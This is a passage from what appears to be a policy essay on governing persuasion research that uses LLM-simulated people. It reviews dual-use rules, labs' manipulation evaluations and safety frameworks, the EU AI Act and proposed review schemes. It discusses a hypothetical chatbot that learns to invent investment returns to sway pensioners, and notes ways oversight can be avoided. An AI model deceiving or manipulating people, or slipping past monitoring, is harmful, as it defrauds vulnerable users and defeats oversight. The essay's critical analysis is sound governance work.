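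Grinbaum and Adomaitis also suggest that one could narrow the field by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The mere possibility of misuse cannot be enough, since nobody blames the maker of a kitchen knife for a stabbing. This threshold works reasonably well for a virus that spreads between ferrets, but a simulated study shows only that a technique influences simulated people. Until the bank used the chatbot, the savings team could truthfully say that it had not demonstrated any potential to harm real customers.

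Their practical recommendations are easier to apply. They want independent people to try to make a model misbehave before its release, and developers to publish the results with the model. For the savings chatbot, outsiders would check whether it lies to customers who sound confused. They also want hidden watermarks in AI-written text so that readers can find out a machine wrote it. This would have helped the users of ChangeMyView, but a watermark doesn't show whether an argument is honest. A campaign could also avoid the watermark by learning a technique from a simulation and having a person write the final message.

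They would also divide responsibility among everyone involved, from those who train a model to those who use it. They think it wrong to hold researchers responsible for everything their system might do. In the savings case, the university team would answer for the tactics it trained and for what it told the bank, and the bank would answer for using the chatbot on customers who could not afford to lose money.

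### Vague criteria and too many projects

Dual-use rules have often failed because scientists could not tell what they required. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe American guidelines that asked researchers to consider, across fourteen categories of damage, scenarios that were "credible", "realistic", "plausible" or "highly unlikely but still credible". They think this language suits lawyers better than biologists, and that the recommendations made little lasting difference to science.

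The 2026 American policy is a little clearer. Under it, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and possible but highly unlikely outcomes do not count. Experts on persuasion would struggle to apply even this test, because they would have to predict whether a technique will work on people, which simulations often predict incorrectly, and then whether anyone will use it to do harm.

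The second prediction is harder to make for behavioural studies than for biology. A more transmissible bird flu is dangerous whoever has it, but a more persuasive chatbot might sell bad investments or help people stop smoking. The team's stated purpose alone would not settle the question, because techniques can move from one subject to another, as the fabrication in the study by Wei and colleagues did.

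Criteria broad enough to cover every harmful technique would also cover much useful research. The study by Wei and colleagues would meet several of them, although its aim was to reduce deception. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that restrictions could make it harder to share models and data, and that small or little-known teams might struggle to comply. They also cite the bioethicist Nicholas Evans, who argues that requiring scientists to work only on certain issues would unjustifiably burden their freedom. The German Joint Committee says that failing to do or publish research can be unethical if it delays a way of protecting people. For example, if a psychologist's research on how fraudsters win trust were stopped or left unpublished, people might wait longer for protection against fraud.

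These are strong reasons not to ban whole areas of influence research or send every project to a full committee, but weaker reasons not to ask a short set of questions about projects that reward a system for changing beliefs or choices. In Germany the committees usually took between a week and three months to deal with an enquiry, which is a real but not prohibitive delay.

### Whether researchers can judge their own work

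Another objection concerns who should judge the research. The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises politicians, recommended national legislation on dual-use research. The DFG and the Leopoldina preferred to let science regulate itself, partly by widening the role of research ethics committees. In *The dual use of research ethics committees*, Salloch (2018) argues that professional self-governance does not protect biosecurity well enough.

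Lack of expertise is part of the problem. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a later proposal, cites Salloch's point that ethics committees, which usually focus on participants, need specific knowledge and guidance to assess biosecurity. They probably need the same kind of help with influence research. A psychologist may know which arguments change minds, and a computer scientist may know how the persuader learned them, but neither necessarily knows how investment fraud works or what a campaign would do with the results.

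The independence of reviewers is also a concern, because researchers who review their colleagues' projects share an interest in seeing research go ahead, and the people who might later suffer from it have no seat on the committee. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that bioethicists disagree about how serious this problem is. Some think self-regulation can work if scientists take part in good faith, while others think it relies too much on their ability to assess security risks.

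The German record is inconclusive, because nine outright rejections in at least 124 cases could mean that the committees are lenient or that researchers rarely propose anything dangerous. More tellingly, the people responsible for security-relevant research who answered Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's survey estimated the visibility of their own committees at less than 50% on average. Researchers who have never heard of the committee will not ask for its advice, and those who see their simulated study as harmless have no reason to look for one.

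Legislation would give reviewers more authority, but someone would still have to define what they review. The American policy covers only research involving biological agents, which is a fairly clear definition but excludes influence research. The Chinese measures cover influence research, but in terms that a government can use against its critics. A law aimed at particular methods, such as rewarding a system for changing beliefs without penalizing it for lying, might avoid both problems, though nobody has tested one.

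Even a well-written dual-use rule may not reach the people most likely to use these techniques. Such rules have usually relied on public funding for enforcement, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that most large developers of generative AI do not need that funding. The university team could lose its grant for training the savings chatbot irresponsibly, but that penalty would not affect a bank that trained the same chatbot with its own money.

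## Companies, campaigns and AI laboratories

A bank that pays for its own savings chatbot usually does not need approval from an ethics board. Organisations that take federal funds for research on people must give the government a written assurance that they will follow the Common Rule, but a company without such funds has normally given no such assurance. Some requirements apply regardless of who pays. The Food and Drug Administration requires board review of drug and device trials, and Maryland applies the Common Rule to all research on people in the state. Both requirements apply only to studies that involve people, so neither would cover a chatbot tested only on simulated pensioners.

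Companies can also argue that product testing is not research, because they want to learn what works on their own customers, not to add to general knowledge. In January 2012 Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether moods spread online. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, which a scientific journal published in 2014. Cornell's board nevertheless decided that the project fell outside its programme, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. If this experiment on real people did not need a board's approval, a company's experiments on simulated people are very unlikely to need it.

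### Simulated customers

Companies have long paid panels of consumers to judge products before launch. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated consumers could do the same job. The researchers, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product.

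When the researchers asked two commercial models for a score from 1 to 5, the models usually gave 3, whereas most people had given 4 or 5. The researchers then let each simulated consumer answer in words. Software compared the meaning of each answer with five reference statements, one for each score, and assigned higher probabilities to the scores whose statements were closest.

The company mainly wanted to know which products people liked best. Human surveys are noisy, so even a second human panel would not rank the products in exactly the same way. The researchers therefore divided the simulation's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other:

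attainment = (correlation of simulated with human ratings) / (correlation between two halves of the human panel)

If the two human halves correlated at 0.70, for example, and the simulation correlated with people at 0.63, attainment would be 90%. GPT-4o reached about 90% with written answers, but this percentage compares two correlations and does not mean that the simulated consumers were right nine times out of ten.

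Li and Ji's warning about realistic answers also applies here. When the researchers left out the consumers' age, income and other details, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a more realistic spread of scores but ranked the products much less well, with attainment falling from 92% to 50%. The study also measured what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they do buy. Choosing which toothpaste to make is hardly manipulation, but a company could use almost the same procedure to choose between sales claims.

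Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying influence in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*. They ran simulated studies for twelve industry partners, using personas partly because untested designs can annoy real customers. A business-services company wanted to know how clients would react to several wordings of new payment and liability terms, without endangering its relationship with them. A music and well-being service found that asking simulated users how they felt built more trust than emphasising science did.

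These ordinary business questions are also about how to get a signature or win trust. Some of the answers changed with the prompts. With detailed personas, acceptance was 17.25 percentage points higher when both the payment and liability terms changed than when only the liability terms changed. Without personas, it was 15.5 points lower, although the prompts also differed in other ways. Zhu and colleagues present their results as ideas to test on people and do not claim to predict what real users will do.

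The paper's three-sentence ethics statement says that all the reported responses are synthetic, that the partners' materials and detailed records stay confidential, and that the partners decided what the researchers could disclose. This protects the companies that commissioned the work, but the statement does not mention the clients who will receive the new letter.

### Simulated voters

Political campaigns in the United States used simulated voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists used the service Aaru to build groups of AI agents resembling voters in a particular area. They could ask these agents about a candidate or an issue, and predict how voters would respond to an advertisement. They also loaded polls and news stories into another service, MiroFish, and asked how an event, such as the end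 of the Iran war, might affect what voters do. Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Democrats were more cautious about AI in general.

The polling company Ipsos had already tried something similar in Britain. In *Marginal Moments*, its trial during a general election campaign, statements by local candidates led four out of five AI personas to prefer a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. News summaries of the televised debates had little effect. Ipsos cautioned that personas cannot fully reproduce how people decide, and thought them most useful for early creative work. Few real voters change party after reading one statement, so a campaign that took the result literally would badly overestimate the effect of its leaflets. The campaign might still conclude, perhaps correctly, that it should talk more about local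 matters.

Political consultants seem comfortable with optimising messages. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). At least 80% thought it ethical to use AI trained on past campaign data to find out which digital advertisements best persuade voters or raise money. But 91% thought it unethical to publish invented testimonials from AI-generated "typical supporters" without saying so. The survey did not cover testing messages on simulated voters. Its results suggest that consultants object strongly to fake voters whom the public can see, and much less to how messages are chosen out of public view.

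The fullest guidance for parties is a decision matrix in *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), which starts with the purpose of the party's focus group. If the party wants to learn how people form political views by talking to each other, the paper advises against simulation, because simulated groups tend to please the questioner, drift out of character and lose minority opinions. If the party only wants to compare messages, simulation can help, depending on how closely the simulated voters are based on data about real ones and how much damage a wrong answer would do. Generic personas are acceptable for low-stakes internal work. For the most consequential decisions, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the party should check the result with people before acting.

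This is sensible advice for a party that wants to avoid fooling itself. Novelli and colleagues also warn that a faction could keep commissioning simulations until it gets the answer it wants. But they define risk as the consequences of a simulation being wrong. Under that definition, a misleading message that works on real voters as it did in simulation would pose little risk, because the party would have got what it wanted.

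Doubts within the industry are also mostly about accuracy. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*, cites a comparison with a long-running American election survey in which 48% of the statistical relationships in the simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones. Nearly a third of those ran in the opposite direction. Simulated opinion could also influence the public without anyone manipulating voters. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, worried that politicians might learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and repeat it back, until the simulated opinion helps to shape the real one.

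Campaigns can also use chatbots to send voters a message that worked in simulation. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes Convos, a company that builds campaign chatbots from a candidate's website and past remarks. A Democratic-aligned group hired it to text more than a million voters in a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use such texts to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These chatbots are separate from simulated audiences, but a campaign could easily use both, and would then learn from real voters' replies which simulated results held up.

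### How AI laboratories test for manipulation

A company or campaign that builds an AI system to persuade people often starts with a general-purpose model from a large AI laboratory. The laboratories therefore have their own reasons to measure how well their models can manipulate. Some of their tests use simulated targets. For example, OpenAI had a model try to persuade GPT-4o to donate money.

Google DeepMind has also tested manipulation on people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI system explicitly instructed to manipulate them, one without such instructions, or a comparison group that used no AI. They measured participants' attitudes before and afterwards, gave them a chance to act on their views, and then debriefed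 them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's efficacy, which is how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, from its propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. A model could try these tactics constantly without success, or succeed with only a few attempts, so a developer that counted only attempts could misjudge the danger.

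The models used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told them to. They were least effective on health questions, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A good result on a single test about dietary supplements, for example, would be weak evidence of whether the same model could talk a pensioner out of her savings. King adds that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in everyday life.

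Google DeepMind released everything needed to repeat the studies with human participants. Outside researchers can check its results and test other companies' models in the same way. Someone trying to make a model more manipulative could also use the materials to test whether they had succeeded. They would still have to recruit people, which costs money and may involve an ethics board. A similar test kit with simulated participants would remove both the recruitment costs and the ethics review.

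### Manipulation in the laboratories' safety frameworks

Large AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks have not consistently included manipulation among those abilities.

OpenAI treated persuasion as one of its main risk categories until April 2025, when it removed the category in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company explained that risks from persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the change meant OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

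In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* as a "critical capability level", meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company calls this threshold exploratory and says that it may change substantially.

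Two details limit the threshold's effect on simulated influence studies. First, it concerns people's interactions with the model. If a campaign used a model to find the most effective lie and then printed that lie on a leaflet, voters would never interact with the model. Second, for misuse risks such as manipulation, Google DeepMind requires itself to reduce the risk only before releasing a model outside the company. For internal use and further development, it relies on background checks and restricted access to prevent misuse by staff.

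At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company consults outside experts as needed. The body may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is logical for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful of them would set the standard. A review by frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called the governance section thin and noted that the company has limited accountability to outsiders.

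According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic published the framework to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy, updated in February 2026, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models.

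Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 with the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It sets out three tiers of severity, with examples, for every risk except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. The company also says its overall approach is still based on its Preparedness Framework, which no longer has a persuasion category.

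OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better against manipulation than testing beforehand. A good argument for this is that an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and repeated messages, and a company can look for those patterns in the use of its product. A test before release shows only what a model can do in a laboratory. Monitoring might also reveal a simulated influence study in progress. If a team ran a million sales conversations with simulated pensioners through OpenAI's service, OpenAI could be the only outsider with a record of them.

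But those conversations would look much like research on preventing fraud, and a monitor would have to guess what the team planned to do next. Monitoring also fails if the team runs an open model on its own computers, as Wei and colleagues did with their simulated prosecutors.

Another limit is that the laboratories wrote these frameworks for disasters, while most fraud and manipulation happens on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the savings chatbot harmed 1,000 customers, they would have to lose an average of $1 million each for the total to reach $1 billion.

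### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Laws on the use of AI can apply to smaller harms. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. To show that a company has broken the ban, a regulator must establish four things:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
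3. It leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

If the savings chatbot invented a fund's past returns and a pensioner lost most of her money, that could meet all four conditions. The bank could reply that the tactic emerged in training and nobody told the chatbot to lie. This defence looks weak because, under the Act's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulation. The third condition may be harder to prove, because the pensioner might have bought the fund anyway. The best evidence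 would be a comparison with similar customers who did not use the chatbot, and perhaps only the bank has it.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into use. It also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. A team in Europe could therefore train the chatbot on any number of invented pensioners, and let it learn any tactics, without breaching the ban. The pre-market exemption does not cover testing on people in real-world conditions, so the Act would apply to a trial on the bank's customers.

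A simulation service already on sale, such as a panel of synthetic voters, does not qualify for the pre-market exemption. But the ban would rarely apply to it, because simulated voters make no real decisions and suffer no losses. The ban probably also doesn't cover a campaign that finds a deceptive argument in simulation and has volunteers repeat it door to door, because the voters would be dealing with a person. Both conclusions about the ban are inferences from its wording.

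National authorities can fine a company that breaks this ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The delays to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern rules on high-risk systems and left the ban in force.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they meet these duties, though following it is not conclusive proof. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

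These are the same four risks as in OpenAI's 2026 framework. OpenAI had dropped persuasion three months before the code came out, so it probably brought persuasion back more because of the law than because it had changed its mind. The missing tiers show that a company can meet the requirement to consider manipulation and still say little about it. The Commission can now press for more, since its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

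The code also calls for open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Such tests would suit models trained to persuade, because their worst tactics may not appear until after training. But the duty to test falls on the developer of the large underlying model. A university team or a bank that fine-tunes a small open model to sell investments would not normally count as the developer of a systemic-risk model, so it would have no duties under the code.

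### Consumer protection law

Consumer law is older and covers more ordinary cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it involves AI. The usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer. If a seller could reasonably foresee that the practice would particularly affect people who are vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, the test is instead how it would affect an average member of that group.

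Simulations could make it easier to prove that a company foresaw its product's effects. If a bank had tested its chatbot on simulated customers with failing memories and found that they agreed more often, it could hardly claim to be surprised when real customers with failing memories did the same. Regulators would need to obtain the test records, however, and a company that knew this might prefer not to keep them.

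In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The commission has no authority over banks, but other federal laws prohibit deception in consumer finance and fraud in selling investments. Claiming an invented investment return would clearly violate any of these laws.

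The table shows how the European rules would apply to five events, assuming that the university and the bank use a small open model. The results are inferences.

| Event | AI Act ban | Code of practice | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university trains the chatbot on invented pensioners | Exempt | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The team publishes its most effective tactics | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
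| The bank's chatbot invents returns, and customers lose their savings | Probably applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| The chatbot says only true things, chosen to frighten lonely customers | Possible, but hard to prove | Does not apply | Possible, if it misleads or puts undue pressure on them |
| A campaign delivers a misleading message that it perfected on simulated voters | Unlikely, unless an AI system delivers it and causes significant harm | Applies only to the developer, if the campaign used a large model | Does not apply |

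The invented returns are the easiest case for a regulator, who can compare the chatbot's words with the fund's accounts and count the money lost. The fourth case is harder because every statement is true. The chatbot might have learned, for example, to mention care-home fees just after a customer says she lives alone. This would still be manipulative under several of the philosophical accounts, but a regulator would have to prove that a true remark distorted her judgement.

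Once a technique is published, people other than its developers can use it. A fraudster who used tactics from the team's paper to trick pensioners could, if found, be punished under consumer and criminal law, but the team would normally have broken neither.

Political persuasion has the fewest limits. Consumer law covers selling, and in the United States the First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is misleading. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, and it is difficult to show that changing a person's vote caused that person such harm. Since October 2025, another EU regulation has restricted the use of personal data to target political advertisements online. That restriction would not affect a campaign that refines its message on simulated voters and then shows everyone the same advertisement, because the campaign uses no personal data for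 targeting.

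## Proposals for governing influence research on simulated people

Few researchers have proposed rules that would cover a campaign like this, or anyone else who uses simulated people to develop manipulation techniques. Most advice on simulated participants is about accuracy. For example, Medina and Mohan (2025), in *Artificial research participants in behavioral science*, would let simulated participants replace people in pilot tests but only supplement them in the main study. This approach suits surveys better than influence research, where the team may choose its message during the pilot.

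A handful of proposals from 2025 and 2026 address more than the accuracy of simulations, and older tools from other fields might be adapted. To protect the people who are later targeted, a proposal has to specify when review happens, who does it and what reviewers can stop. The review also needs funding and has to be hard to avoid.

### Four questions about the simulation

Lin, whose 2025 guide explains how to use language models as psychological simulators, wants ethics review to cover harm to groups as well as to participants. Institutions would consider four questions about a study:

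1. Is simulation appropriate for the research question and the population?
2. What validation with human participants does the study need?
3. How will the researchers report their findings without misrepresenting them?
4. Could the research perpetuate bias or harm the populations it simulates?

Lin's proposal would require review whenever researchers used a language model to simulate people, even if no human took part. This goes well beyond the Common Rule. Lin leaves the process to each institution and does not discuss whether reviewers could refuse a study or who would pay them. A team might avoid review by describing a study of simulated pensioners, for example, as software testing.

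The team behind the savings chatbot could also answer all four questions well. It could explain why simulation suits the project, check the results on 200 real pensioners, label its findings as simulated and avoid stereotypes of old people. The chatbot could still talk pensioners out of their savings, and the validation would have made it more likely to succeed. Lin's examples of harm to a simulated population are about misrepresentation, such as stigmatising people with mental health conditions or trivialising trauma, so it would take a generous reading to include defrauding pensioners.

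### Review in proportion to risk

Bonagiri and colleagues treat manipulation as a central danger of digital twins. They are especially worried about "shadow twins", built without the knowledge or meaningful consent of the person being modeled. A political campaign could use one to test persuasion strategies, and a platform could use one to find when a user is most vulnerable.

Research ethics does not clearly cover a clinic, employer or platform that simulates people's reactions as part of its ordinary business. Bonagiri and colleagues want institutions to treat high-risk simulation much like research on people, whatever they call it, with independent review in proportion to the risk. A twin would count as high-risk if, for example, somebody used it in finance or political persuasion, on vulnerable people, or without meaningful consent. The ability to influence someone would be enough to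 trigger scrutiny, however accurate the twin was. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that an accurate model of a person's weaknesses may be more dangerous than a poor one. Lin's questions about validation do not address this problem.

Reviewers would examine where the data came from, what the person had agreed to, how the institution planned to use the results and how someone else might misuse them. Data collection, simulation and any intervention based on the simulation would each require separate consent. Bonagiri and colleagues also suggest banning the use of twins for political manipulation.

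This scheme would class a bank's project as high-risk on several grounds if the bank trained its chatbot on twins of named customers. It would mostly not apply if the bank used invented pensioners, because it concerns claims about particular people. The scheme partly covers general models that an institution applies to an individual, as when a clinic uses "patients like Diego" to decide how to treat Diego, but a bank could avoid this by giving every customer the same chatbot. Bonagiri and colleagues do not specify who the independent reviewers would be, whether they could block a project or who would pay for them.

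### Policy simulations and training audits

Luo and colleagues warn that simulations could optimise manipulation across a whole society, and they propose conditions for using simulations in government policy. In their view, decision-makers should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. The people simulated should help choose the scenarios and check the results, and should have a formal way to contest them. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the official record should show who made each important choice.

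These conditions would make it harder for a city to claim public support for a driving charge based only on simulated residents. They would do less to prevent manipulation, because if pensioners helped make the simulated pensioners more realistic, a dishonest user would have a better audience to practise on. Luo and colleagues expect policymakers to adopt simulations slowly and think voluntary guidelines could work well in a small field. But campaigns and companies already use simulated audiences, and they can keep the results out of any official record.

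Some researchers who build these systems have suggested safeguards for training. Cheng and colleagues recommend auditing the environments in which models learn to persuade, to prevent deception and other exploitation. Such an audit might have caught the instruction telling Wei and colleagues' simulated jurors to accept all the prosecutor's evidence as true. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* recommends limits on the persuader's strategies, human oversight and deliberate attempts to provoke deception. These suggestions are practical, but they rely on the team that trains the persuader to carry them out, and nobody outside the team is required to check.

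### Review as a condition of funding

Since 2020, Stanford University has run the Ethics and Society Review, which examines research projects for harm to society, including projects with no human participants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. The review was not designed for studies that use simulated participants, but it would suit them because it is triggered by a grant application rather than by the use of human subjects.

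Researchers who applied to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had to submit a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to explain how the project's design would reduce those risks. The instructions told them to consider what would happen if "a company outside of your control", such as the bank in the savings case, "decides to replicate it".

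HAI first judged the proposals on scientific merit and sent the ones it wanted to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying projects and required some of the researchers to respond. HAI released the money only when this process was complete. The panel could recommend against a project, but HAI made the final decision.

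In one of the larger projects, researchers planned to build AI tutors, and the panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to engage. It asked how the team would prevent this, and the team agreed to work with experts on educational equity. A panel could review a persuasive chatbot in the same way, by asking the savings team, before the chatbot learns to lie, why its reward has no term for truth.

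In other cases the panel was lenient. The developers of a system for analysing satellite images acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance. Panel members replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they did not require the developers to respond.

| First-year result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large grants and 35 small ones) |
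| Large grants whose researchers had to respond to the panel | 6 of 6 |
| Small grants whose researchers had to respond | 10 of 35 |
| Small grants on which the panel raised a new risk | 26 of 35 |
| Proposals the panel eventually supported | 41 of 41 |
| Survey respondents who felt the review had influenced their project's design | 58% |
| Survey respondents willing to go through it again | 100% |

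The survey went to the lead researchers of the 35 small grants, and 23 projects responded. With so few responses, the 58% is imprecise; Stanford's Ethics and Society Review gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change to their project. There was no comparison group, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. So the evaluation is fairly good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a process and sometimes change their plans, but it did not measure whether the process made anyone outside the university safer.

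By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI's projects. In one case, researchers developing software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger precautions. After consulting policymakers and other scientists, they decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and the review began to develop its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. It could presumably develop a similar framework for persuasion.

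The review mainly requires academics' time. Together, they had to read at least 82 assigned proposals and statements in the first year. CASBS, the Stanford behavioural science centre that helps run the review, acknowledges support from a charitable foundation.

The easiest way to avoid the review is to get funding elsewhere. The savings team could train a small model on spare university computers or get the bank to pay. A team can also start work before the review. One Stanford researcher could not act on the panel's concerns about data collection because the data had already been collected. Applicants can also play down the risks in their statements. In the early rounds they tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that grant applicants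 generally have little incentive to mention possible harm, because funders' criteria emphasise benefits.

Applicants to the EU's Horizon 2020 programme filled in a checklist of ethical issues, but staff or outside experts also looked at proposals that declared none. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that at least two independent experts screened the proposals that needed it, and that the most serious or complicated went on to a full assessment. A large funder can therefore run such a system, although it too covers only the projects that apply for the funder's money.

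### Review before a technique reaches people

A funding panel reviews a project before anyone knows which tactics the persuader will learn. A later check could happen before a technique developed on simulated people is tried on real ones. Drug development has a similar checkpoint. In the United States, a company must send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial.

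Nobody seems to have worked out an equivalent for influence techniques. The obvious trigger for review would be the first time someone uses a message or model selected or trained on simulated people on real ones, whether in an experiment or a product launch. An ethics board could review a university's test on volunteers, as American boards already do unless the test is exempt. The bank's launch would need a different reviewer, perhaps a financial regulator with the power to delay it. The bank could pay a fee for the review, as drug companies do for many applications.

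The reviewers could read a sample of what the trained chatbot tells simulated customers. If it lies in a proportion q of its conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one lie is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the chatbot lies in 5% of its conversations, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including a lie. If it lies in 1%, the reviewers need about 300 for the same chance. This assumes that they recognise a lie when they read one, so they would also need the facts about the fund. A random sample could easily miss a tactic that the chatbot uses only on confused customers, so reviewers should ask for extra conversations with simulated customers who are confused.

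However, real customers may provoke behaviour that simulated ones did not. The reviewers could therefore let the bank start with a few hundred customers and check their complaints and losses before going further. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) make a related case for studies of people. They argue that review before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that committees should also look back at what happened.

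Review at this point would do little about published techniques. The savings team could describe its best arguments in a paper without triggering review, as long as it never used them on anyone, and a fraudster who read the paper would not apply for permission. Legitimate companies could also avoid review by having a copywriter rewrite the winning message and claiming it was new. Review would work best for trained persuaders, because they are harder to disguise than a written message.

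### Limits on release

Developers can reduce the risk from published techniques by controlling what they release. The idea comes from wider AI development, where OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, because it was worried about misuse. A team that has built a persuasive model could publish its results but not the model, give vetted researchers access, or let people use the model only through a service that keeps records.

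Simulation projects have made very different choices about release. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) tested how changes to an online discussion alter the opinions of simulated users. Its developers decided not to release any component optimised for persuasion beyond what others need for the audit. *OdysSim* has a research-oriented licence, and its documentation discourages certain uses.

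*HumanLLM* (2026) trains models to imitate human psychology, including conformity and deference to authority. Its developers released the models and data to support open research, but advise against using them for political messaging or to manipulate customers. They also recommend monitoring for misuse, which is hard for developers to do once other people have downloaded a model. The belief-network simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Its developers recommend safeguards, but the licence does not require them.

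A restrictive licence gives a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but does little to deter an anonymous fraudster. Withholding the persuader model is more effective, though it also prevents other researchers from checking the results or building defences. A careful developer would also have to consider withholding the simulated audience, because anyone who has a good one and some computing power can train a new persuader against it.

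The developer usually decides on these limits and bears the cost, which is small for withholding a file but can be considerable for running a controlled service. A funder or university could decide instead. The limits are weakest for simple techniques, because a competent team could rebuild many persuaders from the description in a paper and a licence cannot stop people from reusing an argument.

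### Registration and publication

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless researchers registered them before enrolling patients. The main aim was to stop researchers from hiding disappointing results. A similar register for influence studies could record the simulated audience, the reward, the number of versions tested and the people the team expects the result to be used on. It would resemble the repository that Horton suggested for simulated experiments, but outsiders could consult it.

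Registration doesn't require anyone to judge a study, so it is inexpensive and leaves little room for political bias. For the same reason, it doesn't stop any study by itself. It is useful because it lets other people ask questions about studies. A regulator investigating the savings chatbot, for example, could find out whether the team had tested it on simulated customers with dementia. The register would need to keep some details confidential, because fraudsters could use an entry on which pensioners are easiest to persuade.

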